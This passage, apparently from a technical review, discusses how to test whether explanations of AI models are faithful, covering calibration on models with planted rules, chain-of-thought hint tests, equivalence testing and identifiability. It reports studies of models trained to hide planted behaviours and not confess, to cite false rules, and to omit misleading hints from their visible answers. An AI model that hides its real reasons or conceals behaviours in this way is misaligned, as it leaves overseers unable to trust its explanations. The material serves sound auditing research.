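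Diagnosticity also differs from a false pass rate. A measure that gives every faithful explanation 0.9 and every unfaithful one 0.8 has perfect diagnosticity, but with a pass mark of 0.5, every unfaithful explanation passes.

A statistically significant difference can be in the wrong direction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several new measures on two models that an external criterion had already ranked by faithfulness. Every measure found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked the less faithful model higher.

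### Planted rules and synthetic concepts

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts, and a third learned no explanations.

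A separate language model saw ten of a model's decisions, guessed the rule and predicted the other 90. Zhong and colleagues compared its accuracy with and without the model's own explanations:

| Explanations the model had learned | Accuracy from the decisions alone | Accuracy with the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% |

On average, this test's results went in the right direction. True explanations raised accuracy by almost 9 points, and false ones lowered it slightly or not at all, given the margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. But averages over 240 models don't show how often an individual false explanation raised accuracy, which a reader with only one explanation needs to know.

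Zhong and colleagues knew the rules, so they could also check what interpretability tools were detecting. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words. About 47% of the variation in its importance scores came from which fact it was scoring, and only 2% from whether the rule used that fact, so it would have produced much the same list of facts for a model with a different rule. For the best attribution method, whether the rule used the fact accounted for 56% of the variation.

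In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models that they also trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This score measures how often an investigation fails to find the planted behaviour, but not how often a wrong explanation passes, because wrong guesses don't lower the score.

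The concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model normally can't be checked against a list of the correct ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from known concepts. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the concepts but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a test of how well they reconstructed the data would have passed them. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

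*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the standard quality measures for sparse autoencoders. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. One of these two, which measures how well a researcher can remove a misleading association from a classifier, was negatively correlated with true quality at its larger settings. Two of the other measures could not be checked against known concepts because they need real text or a real language model.

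### Hints planted in prompts

Hint tests add a single known cause to an ordinary model's prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to study chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

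If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning omits it, the reasoning doesn't faithfully explain why the model chose B. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful. Suppose the model writes that the professor favours B and that copper conducts heat well, so the answer is B. The researchers know that the hint mattered, but not whether copper's conductivity did. The model may also mention the hint in a final check that had no effect on its choice. A pass therefore shows only that the model reported one cause the researchers already knew about, on one question.

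The measured rates depend on the method used to judge the mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic judges to the same kind of reasoning. A language model rated 69.7% of it faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and locally run models rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points.

These rates depend even more on which text counts as the explanation. Many recent models write private reasoning, called thinking tokens, before a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither place in 11.8%. Across these cases, the visible answers therefore omitted the hint 67% of the time, and the thinking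 omitted it 12% of the time.

In Zaman and Srivastava's hint tests, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful for every combination of model, task and hint. But they argue that an omission may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, because any short text leaves out much of what a network does, and the steps it does describe may be real.

First, they sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or data tags, extra samples made little difference. They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it is weak evidence about the explanation a user reads. Even if each explanation had an 87% chance of omitting the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time.

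Second, other measures often rated the same reasoning faithful, in more than half the cases for some models. One of these was a version of the filler-tokens test, which replaces the reasoning with filler and records only whether the answer changes. In Zaman and Srivastava's earlier study of edited models, that version scored the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one in no more than 5% of pairs, mostly because the two tied, so its ratings are weak evidence in this dispute. The test also can show only that the model used the reasoning, not that the reasoning includes everything that led to the answer.

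The objection does succeed against the broader claim that the reasoning gives all the main causes of the answer. An omitted hint shows that this claim is false, just as the omitted postcode shows that the word "exactly" is wrong in the consultant's rule. The stated steps may still have contributed to the answer.

Some researchers instead use human judgement as the standard for whether an explanation is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) scores eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning against expert labels on more than 1,000 examples. The experts could not see how the models actually reached their answers either, so a detector that matches their labels may be measuring what people find plausible rather than faithfulness.

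### Whether built models are too easy to explain

Critics of calibration argue that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually plant a rule by training the model on little else, which can leave an obvious trace, whereas ordinary training spreads its effects over millions of examples.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found strong evidence that the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained further models on the outputs of the first group. An activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words,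 led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the models trained on their outputs. Quirks blended into a model's normal training data were also among the hardest to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their best tool exposed more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents about them, but helped much less with models trained on examples of them.

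One reply is that easy models still set a useful minimum standard. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in their small networks will not find it in a large language model, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their planted rules. This justifies distrusting a method that fails on built models, but gives no reason to trust one that succeeds.

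Even the first half of that reply assumes that built models are easier, which is not always true. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the models with planted rules and found that the training had damaged them. Their conversation scores had dropped to 86% of the original model's, partly because they had learned to answer in a single word. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. Across 19 of the models with quirks, the logit lens also worked better on those with higher general knowledge scores (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations for one tool, but they suggest that the damage causes some of the failures on built models.

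Another reply is to make the built models more realistic. The weights of Gupta and colleagues' networks are distributed much like those of normally trained ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that reproduces several known problems with sparse autoencoders on real language models, including autoencoders that reconstruct well but learn poor concepts. That makes the data a better stand-in, although researchers can check it only against problems they have already noticed.

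Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models built in many different ways. Their figures, like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, measure how often tools find the truth, so we can't tell from them whether false passes become more or less common when a model is harder to read. A researcher who calibrates a test of faithfulness should therefore report its false pass rate separately for each kind of model. If the invented test passed 5% of false explanations on compiled networks and 40% on models that learned from another model's outputs, a passing explanation would have an 83% chance of being faithful on the first kind of model and a 37% chance on the second. For a model not built to a known design, the researcher would have to justify using either rate.

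## Showing that the error is small instead of failing to find one

Calibration measures how often a test passes false explanations of purpose-built models, but that rate may differ on a new model. For claims about how often an explanation disagrees with a model, an auditor can cap the false pass rate in advance with an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The auditor chooses a tolerance, the largest disagreement rate that still counts as faithful. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least that high, and the explanation passes only if the data reject it.

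With the hypotheses reversed, the 5% significance level limits how often an explanation outside the tolerance passes. In tests that pass an explanation by retaining the null hypothesis, it limits how often a faithful explanation fails. The reversal also means that having too little data makes a pass less likely instead of more likely.

Drug regulators adopted this approach because any small trial can fail to find a difference between a generic drug and the original. Under the standard described in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), the generic's maker must show, with a 90% confidence interval, that the ratio of the two drugs' average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

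### The 40% rule with a tolerance of 1%

Suppose the lender will accept the 40% rule if it disagrees with the model on fewer than 1 applicant in 100. The null hypothesis is that the error rate $p$ is 1% or more. The auditor draws $n$ applicants at random and passes the rule if there are no mismatches. If $p$ is exactly 1%, the chance of a pass is $0.99^n$, and it is lower still if $p$ is larger. To keep it at or below 5%, the auditor needs

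$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 applicants. If none of the 299 shows a disagreement, the auditor can reject an error rate of 1% or more at the 5% level.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the general rule for random testing. An auditor needs on the order of $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ queries to have at least a $1-\delta$ chance of finding something that happens with probability above $\epsilon$. That is about 300 queries when $\epsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 5%. The rule gives no guarantee for anything rarer than $\epsilon$.

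The 40% rule is wrong about 0.2% of applicants, which is within the tolerance, so it should pass. But a single mismatch fails it, and a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one. The auditor can make this kind of failure less likely, without raising the false pass rate, by using a larger sample and allowing a few mismatches, as long as the auditor sets the sample size and the number of allowed mismatches beforehand.

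| Mismatches allowed | Applicants needed | Chance that the 40% rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

A pass is the correct result, because the error rate is below 1%. But the rule is wrong about every low-debt applicant from one postcode, so the lender's explanation would be false for about 200 of every 100,000 applicants. The audit verified the claim the lender chose to test, that mismatches are rare, but not that the rule has no exceptions.

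### Two one-sided tests

An error rate can only be too high, but a circuit can score either higher or lower than the full model. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure for such cases, known as two one-sided tests. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference and $\delta$ the tolerance. The two null hypotheses are

$$H_{01}:\ \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_{02}:\ \Delta \ge \delta$$

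The researcher tests each null hypothesis at the 5% level and concludes that the difference is within the tolerance only after rejecting both. The false pass rate is still no more than 5%, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true and a false pass requires rejecting it.

Confidence intervals give the same answer. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and $SE$ its standard error, then in a large sample the first test rejects when $\hat\Delta - 1.645\,SE$ is above $-\delta$, and the second when $\hat\Delta + 1.645\,SE$ is below $\delta$. Both happen exactly when the interval

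$$\hat\Delta \pm 1.645\,SE$$

lies wholly between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This is a 90% interval, because each test leaves out 5% at one end. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove the match for small samples too, with a larger multiplier than 1.645. They recommend reporting the interval beside the tolerance, so that a reader who prefers a different tolerance can apply it.

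A researcher can run this test alongside an ordinary test for a difference, and Lakens lists four possible combinations of results. In the examples below, the tolerance for a circuit's average score is 0.5 in either direction.

| 90% interval for circuit minus model | Significant difference? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 to 1.1 | Yes | Not shown |
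| −0.4 to 0.9 | No | Not shown |

A researcher who looked only for a significant difference would pass the circuits in both the first and last rows. In the last row, however, the circuit's true average could be almost a full point above the model's. The second circuit differs from the model, but by too little to matter for this purpose.

### A win rate near one half

The equivalence test from Shi and colleagues passes a circuit unless the data show that its win rate is more than 10 percentage points from 50%. A reversed test would pass the circuit only if the data reject both a win rate of 40% or less and a win rate of 60% or more.

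Their 40 sequences for the induction circuit are too few for this. Even if the circuit won on exactly 20 of them, the 90% interval would extend

$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.13$$

each way, from 0.37 to 0.63, and would not fit between 0.4 and 0.6. An exact binomial calculation agrees. Rejecting a win rate of 40% or less takes at least 22 wins, and rejecting one of 60% or more takes at most 18, so no result could pass.

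Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, assuming that the true difference is zero. For a win rate it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 214$$

so about 215 draws give 80% power. The figure 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance of failure. A sound circuit can fail at either end of the range, so the formula divides the permitted 20% between the two ends. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.842 instead, the value for a single one-sided test, in tables meant to give 80% power. That formula would give 155 draws here, with a power of only about 60%.

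Even 215 draws are enough only if the true win rate is one half. If it is 0.55, the test has to distinguish 0.55 from 0.6, which takes about 620 draws. Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample.

A circuit can fail an equivalence test because the study was too small. Knopov and Shvai describe an experiment that compared two ways of training a model, with two runs for each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the experiment did not pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01 (p = 0.33). They calculated that the study had about a 3% chance of passing. It would have needed about 12 runs per method for 80% power, even if the methods were identical.

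Large errors in opposite directions can also produce a win rate near one half. The researcher could instead measure how often the circuit's score differs from the model's by more than a set amount, such as 0.5, and count each such case as a mismatch. If 299 random prompts produced no mismatches, that would show that gaps this large occur on fewer than 1% of prompts.

### Why sampling cannot verify exact agreement

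The auditor has to choose a tolerance because no sample is large enough to show that the rule and the model never disagree. Suppose they disagree on 1 in 100 million applicants. A random sample of a million applicants would still contain no mismatch 99% of the time, so an auditor who took that result as proof of no errors would almost always wrongly conclude that this rule has none. Drawing more applicants doesn't solve the problem, because if the error rate were small enough, the larger sample would probably contain no mismatch either.

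Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, worked out which hypotheses random samples can verify. In their definition, a hypothesis is verifiable if, for any limit on the chance of error, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

- If the hypothesis is false, the chance of concluding that it is true stays within the limit at every sample size.
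- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of concluding that it is true approaches 100% as the sample grows.

A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable. Genin and Kelly compare this with watching an unknown computer program run. An observer can verify that the program stops, by seeing it stop, but can never verify that it will run forever.

A theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a hypothesis is verifiable if and only if it is an open set in the space of probability distributions. An open set contains none of its boundary points, which are the points that have both members and non-members of the set arbitrarily close to them. The weak topology defines closeness here, but for an error rate it is just the distance between two numbers from 0 to 1.

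| Hypothesis about the error rate $p$ | Boundary | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ | 0, inside the hypothesis | No | Yes |
| $p < 0.01$ | 0.01, outside the hypothesis | Yes | No |
| $p \le 0.01$ | 0.01, inside the hypothesis | No | Yes |

A sample with no errors can't establish that the error rate is exactly zero, because a small nonzero rate could also have produced it. But if the error rate is below a tolerance of 1%, a large enough sample can detect the gap between the two. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test has to include the tolerance itself, because no sample can distinguish an error rate of exactly 1% from rates very slightly above or below it.

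Genin and Kelly give the example of a coin. Repeated tosses can refute the claim that its chance of heads is exactly 0.5, but cannot verify it. They can verify that the chance is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Shi and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the win rate is strictly within 0.1 of one half, so data can verify it, but their test can only reject it or fail to reject it.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, call this a lax notion of verifiability, so a hypothesis's failure to meet it is more telling. The notion is lax partly because it requires success only in the limit and sets no bound on the number of draws. If the true error rate is 0.9% and the tolerance is 1%, the auditor needs about 59,000 applicants for 80% power.

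*Making 'null effects' informative* notes an exception for populations small enough to examine completely. A lender with 50,000 past decisions can compare the rule with all of them and establish exact agreement on those 50,000. This doesn't establish agreement on next year's applicants, and a guarantee for every possible input requires a proof.

Scientists who simulate physical systems have had a similar argument. In *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) discuss the claim by Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Sornette and colleagues accept that no test proves a hypothesis true. But they define validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the world for its intended uses, and note that physics succeeds by seeking approximate answers. Similarly, data can support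 the claim that an explanation's error is within a set tolerance, even though they can't prove that the explanation is exactly faithful.

### What happens as samples grow

Explanations are usually simpler than models, so the two almost never agree exactly, and a test with a large enough sample will detect the difference. Suppose a circuit's score is on average 0.01 higher than the model's, and the difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. A test for any difference will almost certainly miss this with 100 prompts but detect it 80% of the time with about 78,500, even though the circuit is equally good in both cases.

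With a tolerance of 0.1, the equivalence test behaves in the opposite way. The circuit has no realistic chance of passing on 100 prompts but will almost certainly pass on 78,500. The larger study may well find both a significant difference and equivalence. Tomek and colleagues point out that these results are compatible, since a real difference can be too small to matter.

Someone who wants an explanation to pass an equivalence test therefore has a reason to collect more data, as long as its error really is within the tolerance.

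### Who chooses the tolerance

Statistics cannot supply the tolerance. *baymedr*, a paper on software for medical trials, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example of a tolerance with a clear basis. Patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long, and they start to report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a change of 9 millimetres, so a trial can use that as the smallest difference that matters.

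Tomek and colleagues describe another approach, which bases the tolerance on how large an effect would have to be to matter. Suppose a drug weakens a muscle, and a researcher suspects that acid is the cause. Earlier work suggests that acidity would have to shift by about 0.3 pH units to weaken the muscle that much, so the researcher might set a cautious tolerance of 0.1. Showing that the shift is smaller than 0.1 would be evidence that acid alone doesn't explain the weakness. Similarly, someone who plans to use a circuit to predict which prompts a model will get wrong could work out how large an error would spoil the predictions and set the tolerance below that.

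Where no such reasoning is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, for example, the tolerance would be 0.414 standard deviations. This may be a reasonable way to start in psychology, but it is a poor way to judge an explanation. An auditor who can test only 40 applicants can show at best that the error rate is below about 7.2%. If that figure became the tolerance, the standard would depend on how many applicants the auditor could test instead of on the harm that a wrong explanation can do.

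The lender would also prefer a looser tolerance than applicants would. Anyone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can always make it just wide enough for the explanation to pass. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, one made smaller or changed to need less computation, performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance.

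Researchers who did not choose a tolerance beforehand can still report the narrowest tolerance at which their data would pass the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results exclusion bounds, meaning effect sizes the data rule out, rather than evidence of equivalence. One of its bounds was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive because a sensible tolerance would have been narrower.

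### Average error and worst-case error

An average can be within the tolerance while individual errors are large. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same language model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 percentage points. But only the first version solved 9.12% of the problems, and only the second solved 8.54%, so they differed on 17.66% of the problems, about 30 times the difference in accuracy. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

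An auditor who compared only the total number of refusals could miss errors in an explanation in the same way, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Comparing decisions applicant by applicant prevents this, but the auditor still averages the results over applicants, the most common of the aggregation rules that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

The auditor could replace the mean with the highest error rate in any postcode. The null hypothesis is then that at least one postcode has an error rate of 1% or more, and the explanation passes only if the auditor can reject an error rate that high in a separate test for each postcode. As with the two one-sided tests, the auditor does not need to correct for multiple tests. If a postcode does have an error rate of 1% or more, the explanation can pass only if the test for that postcode gives the wrong result, which happens at most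 5% of the time.

To show that the error rate among low-debt applicants is below 1% in every postcode, the auditor would need to test 299 of them from each of the 400 postcodes, or 119,600 in total. Testing one from each is only enough to catch a fault that affects *every* low-debt applicant in a postcode.

Testing each group separately covers only the groups the auditor thought to list. The model might treat self-employed applicants under 25 differently, and a test by postcode could miss this if those applicants are spread thinly over all the postcodes. Random sampling cannot bound the error on the worst input, because that input may have almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

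### New applicants and reused samples

The result applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the lender starts advertising in the affected postcode and low-debt residents there grow from 1 in 500 applicants to 1 in 20, the error rate of the 40% rule rises from 0.2% to 5%, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

Knopov and Shvai make a related distinction for benchmarks. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from having used these particular test items by resampling them or by drawing new ones from the same source. But to learn how the results would differ on another benchmark, they need several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise. Similarly, if researchers have tested a circuit on sentences about John and Mary going to the store, a thousand more sentences from the same template will narrow the interval but won't show whether the result holds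 for other kinds of sentence.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose the explanation before seeing the sample. Suppose the consultant proposes 20 rules and the auditor tests them all on the same applicants. To keep the chance of passing any bad rule at 5%, the auditor can test each at the 0.25% level, which requires 597 applicants without a mismatch instead of 299. Testing 1,000 rules requires 986, so the auditor can allow for a long list with a moderately larger sample if the consultant discloses the list.

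No such adjustment works if the consultant has fitted the explanation to the sample. If the consultant looks at the mismatches and adds an exception for each one, the revised rule will agree with the model on every applicant in the sample, whatever its error rate on other applicants. The auditor then needs new applicants to test the revised rule.

### Auditing a separate explanation for each person

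The figure of 299 applies only if the consultant supplied one rule for everybody, so that each applicant drawn tests the same rule. Many methods instead produce local explanations, each of which describes the model only for inputs similar to a particular one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that auditing them can require far more data.

A local explanation for an input $x$ can consist of a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model there. For example, an applicant might learn that the model refuses everyone with an income between 30,000 and 35,000 and a debt between 15,000 and 18,000. The local loss is the share of real inputs in the region that $g_x$ and the model classify differently.

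To score the whole set of explanations, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg have the auditor set a threshold $\gamma$ and estimate the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. They chose this over averaging the local losses because an average cannot distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. With a threshold of 10%, an explanation counts as bad whether it is wrong on 12% of its region or on all of it.

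The auditor receives only a random sample of inputs, the model's outputs on them, and their explanations. To check the explanation for one applicant, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. The check therefore depends on the locality $\lambda$, the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If every region contains one applicant in a million, an auditor with 10,000 applicants will find, on average, 0.01 others in each applicant's region. Almost every explanation will then cover only one applicant in the sample, the one who received it, and can easily be right about that applicant.

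Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, for any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ on which the method gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time if the number of inputs is no more than

$$n = \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the precision the auditor wants, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When $\epsilon$ is small, the requirement is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. The theorem assumes that $\epsilon$ is below 1/48, $\gamma$ is below 1/3, $\lambda$ is small compared with $\epsilon$, and the data are not concentrated on isolated points.

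The hard part of the proof was to show that an auditor with too few sampled inputs in each region can't make up for it by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed random models for which this fails, because fewer than about $1/\epsilon$ sampled inputs from a region give no information about whether its explanation is good.

They also found an auditing method that always succeeds with a number of inputs roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, for a fixed precision and threshold. Together, the two results show that locality largely determines how much data the auditor needs in the worst case, but not that every set of explanations with small regions is hard to audit. Because the smallest region determines $\lambda$, a few tiny regions among many large ones can make the upper bound much higher than necessary.

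Regions tend to shrink as the number of input features grows. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Near any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that separates the answers with a flat boundary must either have a local loss of at least 1/6 or use a region with probability of at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This limit is about 1 in 20,000 with 10 features and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20, and a lender is unlikely ever to have 1.2 billion applicants.

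They argue that common explanations of image classifiers have the same problem, since a map of important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to predict the model's behaviour on another. This argument is less secure than the theorem, because they did not measure the regions and gradient-based methods do not specify any. Their framework also excludes attributions based on Shapley values, which have no obvious region or local classifier.

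The main solution is to give the auditor more access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot guarantee that explanations in high dimensions are accurate, but that an auditor with access to the model might be able to. They leave open what kind of access would be enough.

A simple calculation suggests how much choosing inputs could help. Suppose the auditor can run the model on realistic applicants drawn from inside any region. The auditor picks 299 explanations at random and checks each on 299 such applicants, which takes about 90,000 queries. If there are no mismatches, the auditor can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that 1.1% or more of the explanations are each wrong on at least 1% of their region. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features. The difficulty is instead in producing realistic applicants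 from a region that may contain only one real person.

Knowing the type of model can reduce the number of queries much further. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a feature, such as a postcode, ever affects the decision. If the model is linear, which means it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, one query can be enough. The auditor picks an input and asks for the most similar one that would receive the opposite decision. The change between the two inputs is proportional to the weights, so if the postcode stays the same, its weight is zero.

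This depends on the provider answering truthfully and on the model being linear. The lender's model is not linear, because it penalises the postcode only when debt is low. An auditor who asked about a high-debt applicant from a different postcode would learn that lower debt alone would have led to approval, and would wrongly conclude that the postcode never matters.

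## Different explanations that pass the same test

An auditor who finds the postcode fault can revise the 40% rule to say that the model also refuses low-debt applicants from that postcode. But suppose everyone in the postcode applies through one broker, who has no clients anywhere else. A rule that names the broker instead of the postcode would then make the same prediction for every applicant the lender has ever had. The two rules give different reasons for the same refusals, but both would pass the equivalence test, whether it used 299 new applicants or 299,000.

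### Identifiability

Identifiability is the property that the available evidence and criteria single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines it with three choices that a researcher makes before testing: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the model, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the model's. The error of an explanation $e$ is

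$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer to } q \text{ under } e)\big]$$

The explanation is identifiable if only one member of the class has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless.

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of $L_\mu$, but it can't distinguish two explanations that give the same answer to every question in $\mu$, because their errors are equal and so are their estimates on any sample. If the postcode rule is true, an audit of ordinary applicants has no chance of showing that the broker rule is false at any sample size, so the audit has zero severity against the broker rule. The data are also equally probable under both rules, so the audit doesn't change the odds between them.

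Joshi and colleagues compare this situation with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. No amount of looking at them or weighing them would tell them apart, but a magnet would. In the loan audit, an invented applicant who lives in the postcode but applies directly serves the same purpose as the magnet. If the model refuses that applicant despite a low debt, the broker rule is wrong.

### Thin evidence and redundant pathways

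*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of the problem. Underspecification means the evidence doesn't give enough information to choose between explanations, as with the postcode and the broker. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns without intervening, such as probes. Overdetermination means the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

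The main remedy for underspecification is to narrow the class of admissible explanations. If the lender can show that the model never receives the broker's name, the broker rule is ruled out. The restriction is then an assumption that readers can check, and the paper recommends that researchers report it as one. An auditor who never thought of the broker would also have only one rule left, but would have no grounds for excluding the other.

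The main remedy for overdetermination is to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. The paper illustrates this with a small network whose input is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every part outside it to 0. The circuit's prediction for an intervention comes from this reduced network, so intervening on a part outside the circuit doesn't change the prediction.

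| Circuit | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits score perfectly on ordinary inputs, but only the circuit with both parts still does when the interventions are added. Adding questions to a test can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

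Here it is obvious which interventions will distinguish the circuits. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### Searching small networks exhaustively

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

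Researchers tried two common strategies. In one, they looked for circuits first and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR (exclusive or) perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in 536 different ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

In the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could be carrying it out. They tested each candidate placement of the algorithm in the network with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input. They then made the matching swap in the algorithm and compared the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

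Some of these explanations give conflicting accounts of how the network computes its answer. In another network of the same design, a neuron in the second hidden layer has a low value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when neither is, and a high value when exactly one is. The neuron means "not both" if the researcher counts the middle value as "on", but if the researcher counts it as "off", the neuron means "exactly one", which is already the final answer. In one consistent reading of this circuit, the output copies that neuron, while in another it ignores that neuron and reverses the value of a different one.

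Other readings are equivalent but counted separately. For example, two of the 24 readings of the same circuit disagree only about what the neuron would do if both inputs were 1 and, at the same time, neither was, which cannot happen. The totals therefore overstate the number of different explanations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. None of the networks had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four tasks. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function also had more than one explanation.

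These networks are far simpler than a language model, though Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should show why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

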